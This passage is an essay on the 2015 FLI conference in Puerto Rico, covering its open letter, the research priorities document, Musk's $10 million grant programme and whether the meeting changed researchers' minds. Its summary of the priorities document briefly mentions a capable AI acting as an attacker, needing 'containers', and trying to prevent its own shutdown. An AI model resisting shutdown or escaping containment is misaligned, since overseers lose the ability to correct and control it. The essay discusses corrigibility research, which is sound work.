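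The error in the date supports Sutton's broader argument. AlphaGo combined the sampling search in his chart with deep learning and reinforcement learning, which are all general methods that improve with more computation. It first learned from records of human games, but a 2017 successor learned without them and played better. Sutton's first date for human-level AI, 2030, is still ahead, but his trend line for Go did not account for a change of method, which is a good reason to be wary of any date for human-level AI that relies on extrapolation.

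Sutton is now sceptical of the language models that many people regard as the triumph of his ideas. In the podcast interview *Richard Sutton*, he told Patel that the models imitate people instead of learning from the consequences of their own actions, and that he expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them.

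## The open letter, the grant and later accounts of the meeting

Dileep George and Bostrom both signed the open letter that FLI published after the meeting, although George thought a shortage of data would prevent an intelligence explosion and Bostrom thought one might be fast. The letter commits its signatories to little, which helps explain why both could sign it. Russell and colleagues begin the letter with recent successes such as speech recognition and driverless vehicles, and suggest that AI might help end disease and poverty. They then recommend more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", and explain that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

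The open letter doesn't mention superintelligence, human-level AI or extinction. It contains no request for a pause, a law or any particular sum of money. Its only word for the dangers is "pitfalls", and the details are left to the attached research priorities document. That document is presented as a set of examples, so a person could sign the letter without endorsing every item.

### Who signed, and when

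FLI gathered signatures during the meeting, and according to Conn, "essentially everyone had signed" by the end. The letter was public by 11 January 2015, when CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reprinted it and counted over 70 signatories. Galef announced it on FLI's website the same day in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015). FLI's current page for the letter is dated 28 October 2015, which is probably when FLI moved the text to its new website. A press release from July has the same date.

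The early signatories weren't all guests. They included the physicist Stephen Hawking, as well as Norvig and Horvitz, who may not have travelled to San Juan. Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, three of the best-known researchers in deep learning, also signed early, though none was on the programme. Hawking and Musk both sat on FLI's scientific advisory board (The Register, 2015), so they were less independent than the press coverage implied.

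Conn's claim that "essentially everyone" signed is hard to check. *AI Magazine*, which AAAI publishes, printed the letter from Russell and colleagues in its winter 2015 issue with a list of the earliest signatories. The list includes 14 of the 17 San Juan speakers, but not McAfee, Sutton or Vladeck, and it also lacks two panellists, Hanson and Walker. Any of the five may be on the complete list, which is much longer. Sutton has objected to controlling AI, but there is no evidence that he refused to sign.

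Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time the magazine went to press, and FLI's website now gives a total of 11,251. These totals are weak evidence of AI researchers' opinions, because the signatories also included students, filmmakers and health-care workers.

### The research priorities document

The attached document is much more informative than the letter. János Kramár and Richard Mallah contributed heavily to the first draft, and many participants commented on it, including Hassabis and Calo, who left no slides. Russell and colleagues published a later revision in *AI Magazine*. It covers economics and law as well as computer science, and its questions include which jobs machines will take over first and whether anyone could enforce a ban on autonomous weapons. The technical part has four headings: verification, validity, security and control.

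Verification means proving that a system meets its formal requirements, or answering the question "Did I build the system right?" Researchers did this for seL4, the core of an operating system, by checking it mathematically against a specification to rule out crashes and unsafe operations. Self-driving cars are harder to verify because their designers know only part of the world the cars will drive in. The designers may only be able to prove that a car acts correctly given the information it has. Systems that rewrite themselves are harder still because, under Gödel's incompleteness theorems, a powerful formal system can't prove in any straightforward way that a similar system is reliable.

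A proof of this kind has the form

$$\phi \Rightarrow \psi,$$

where $\phi$ stands for assumptions about the environment and $\psi$ for requirements on the system's behaviour. Validity covers the ways in which a system can pass such a test and still behave badly. First, $\phi$ may be false. A car proved safe on dry roads could still crash on ice. Second, $\psi$ may be the wrong requirement. The designers of the robot vacuum cleaner, for example, should have specified a clean floor. No proof can rule out the second mistake, because nobody has a separate formal definition of "beneficial" to check $\psi$ against.

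Security means preventing unauthorised people from manipulating a system. The document's example is Heartbleed, a bug in widely used encryption software that let attackers read private data from servers. Better-verified software would have fewer such bugs. A very capable AI could also be the attacker itself, so Russell and colleagues suggest research on "containers" in case the problems of validity and control remain unsolved.

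Control is about what people can do after they have made a mistake: "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" A simple case is a car that must safely return control to its driver. In the long term, a more capable system might try to prevent its own shutdown. Russell and colleagues wanted research on "corrigible" systems, which would not resist being shut down, and the problem looked tractable to them.

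"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" mentions the intelligence explosion only at the end of its section on control, where it quotes the AAAI panel's scepticism about it. The paper's case for long-term research doesn't depend on an explosion being likely. It compares the research to home insurance, which is worth buying even if the house will probably never burn down. This is a good argument for modest spending. It also meant that people could support the same research whether they put the chance of superintelligence at 2% or 80%.

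### Two readings of the letter

The letter's vagueness soon caused trouble. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), published the week the letter came out, accused the BBC and the technology site CNET of turning a calm document into a warning of doom. Selman told the magazine that one purpose of the letter was to reduce such hysteria. He said superintelligence was one thing people could worry about, "but it's not that big of a worry for us", and that research on it was a job for "a few people". Krakovna was also alarmed that reporters had focused on superintelligence.

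Then Musk announced his gift, and the writer admitted in an update to underplaying FLI's interest in the subject. Musk said in his video announcement that it wasn't clear humanity could recover from some of the possible outcomes. Within a week, one participant had described the letter as a corrective to fears of catastrophe, and Musk, another participant, had talked about catastrophe while citing the letter as his reason for giving $10 million.

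Critics of the research agenda repeatedly read it as hostile to AI. Late in 2015 Robert Atkinson, the president of the think tank ITIF, attributed it to "Luddite-induced paranoia". Russell and Tegmark (2015), in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, called the charge bizarre. The charge describes the signatories poorly, since many of them built AI for a living.

### Musk's $10 million

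The safest date for the announcement of the gift is 15 January 2015, when FLI issued its press notice, which Siegel republished. In a review of the year written in December, Conn wrote that Musk announced it "at the end of the conference". He may have told the guests privately and the public later, or Conn may have compressed the story. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making project set up by GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures, puts the announcement after the conference, in an account that FLI's staff reviewed before publication.

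FLI says the researchers' agreement moved Musk to make the gift (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). Musk didn't need to be convinced of the danger, since he had already tweeted that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes" (Khatchadourian, 2015, *The Doomsday Invention*, a *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom). But the letter could still have shown him that mainstream researchers were willing to take money for this work.

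CSER reported that most of the money was for technical research and the rest was for fields such as economics, law and policy. FLI set aside $6 million for the first round. By 30 March about 300 teams had applied for a total of roughly $100 million, and FLI invited the strongest quarter to submit full proposals (Future of Life Institute, 2015). On 1 July Tegmark announced in *And the winners are…* (2015) that 37 winning teams would share about $7 million over three years.

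The extra money came from Open Philanthropy, which contributed $1,186,000 because it thought FLI would otherwise have to reject good proposals. The grant also solved a problem created by Musk's requirement that FLI spend his money evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. Under that rule, FLI could hardly use all of his money if it funded any shorter projects. Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction* gives August as the grant's formal date, but FLI had already counted the money in its July announcement. About $4 million of Musk's gift remained for later rounds.

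Several grant winners had been in San Juan. Russell and Christiano each led a project on how machines could learn what people value. Roff Perkins won money to study "meaningful human control" of weapons, Dietterich won money to study how a system could recognise that it was failing in an unfamiliar situation, and Rossi also won a grant. Other grants went to people with no role in the San Juan programme, such as Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon, who wanted AI systems to explain their decisions.

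The largest award was $1.5 million, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015). Khatchadourian says Bostrom's institute received the same amount from Musk for a policy unit. He also reports that the institute was helping to evaluate the proposals, which looks like a conflict of interest. It is somewhat reassuring that Open Philanthropy's representatives, who attended the panel's final meeting, thought its recommendations were based on quality.

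Open Philanthropy was less happy with other parts of the process. Dario Amodei, now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, helped them review the first-round applications, and they found significantly fewer very strong proposals than they had expected from FLI's figures. FLI also told finalists that requests below $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Open Philanthropy suspected that this had driven away some strong teams from leading institutions and left deep learning under-represented. That gap was unfortunate because deep learning was responsible for much of the progress that had made people take the subject seriously.

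### Whether the meeting changed minds

Tegmark expected the guests to fight, or at least joked that he did. He told Khatchadourian that they were not usually in the same room, and that someone had advised him to put Valium in their drinks. But by the time Bostrom's session began on Sunday afternoon, they "were ready to listen to each other".

Khatchadourian contrasts this with the AAAI panel's meeting about six years earlier. Horvitz, then the society's president, chose to hold it at Asilomar because biologists had met there in 1975. The AI researchers doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen and worried that the gathering itself might cause unfounded alarm. Selman remembered the mood as "it's all academic—it's not going to happen". The San Juan meeting instead led to a letter calling for more research.

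The two outcomes were more alike than they sound. The earlier panel had also called for more research, including on ways of "understanding and verifying" how complex systems behave, which is close to what the 2015 letter recommends. Not everyone at the first meeting was dismissive. David McAllester, who led the group on long-term questions, told Khatchadourian he was uncomfortable claiming to be 99% certain that people were safe for fifty years. Many of the sceptics could probably have signed the 2015 letter in 2009. The change by 2015 was that so many prominent researchers were willing to sign such a statement publicly.

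FLI claimed more than this. Conn writes that relatively few AI researchers were thinking about safety before the conference, but that essentially everyone had signed by the end. This compares the whole field with some 80 invited guests, at least a dozen of whom belonged to organisations concerned with long-term risk. Others, such as Russell, Selman and Tallinn, had helped to organise the meeting. To show that the meeting changed minds, FLI would have needed to ask the guests about the risks before and after it. Khatchadourian mentions a survey in Puerto Rico about when AI would match human reasoning, but a single survey can't show a change, and a person can expect human-level AI soon without worrying about it.

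A signature isn't good evidence of worry either. Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, signed the letter but called the fear of machine intelligence a "Frankenstein complex". He later wrote an article denying that experts saw superintelligence as a threat, and MIT Technology Review published a reply, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Hinton signed too, and later in 2015 he told Bostrom that he expected AI "no sooner than 2070". At the time, he was more afraid of what governments would do with it.

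Khatchadourian, an outside reporter who interviewed sceptics as well as believers, noticed the same shift, which lends FLI's account some support. But no journalists attended the San Juan meeting, and his description of the mood there comes from Tegmark, its host. *From The New Yorker* (Conn, 2015) mentions that his main subject, Bostrom, sat on FLI's advisory board. His best independent evidence is about the years between the two meetings, when deep learning produced results that surprised even specialists. For example, Tom Mitchell told him that he no longer felt, as he had 25 years earlier, that there were "gaping holes" in the field's ideas. The San Juan meeting can't explain much of that change. Khatchadourian also found that most researchers who had begun to think about ethics were working on nearer problems such as privacy and unemployment, which Bostrom feared would "swallow up" the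 long-term concerns.

The shift among researchers was therefore probably real, but much of it seems to have happened before the meeting in San Juan. The meeting's effect on funders is easier to see. GiveWell had paused its inquiry into AI risk to wait for the conference. In March 2015 Open Philanthropy made the risk a priority, and around May it told FLI to expect at least $1 million. Open Philanthropy was already interested and doesn't credit the conference with changing its mind, but it praised the meeting for producing "a decisive result".
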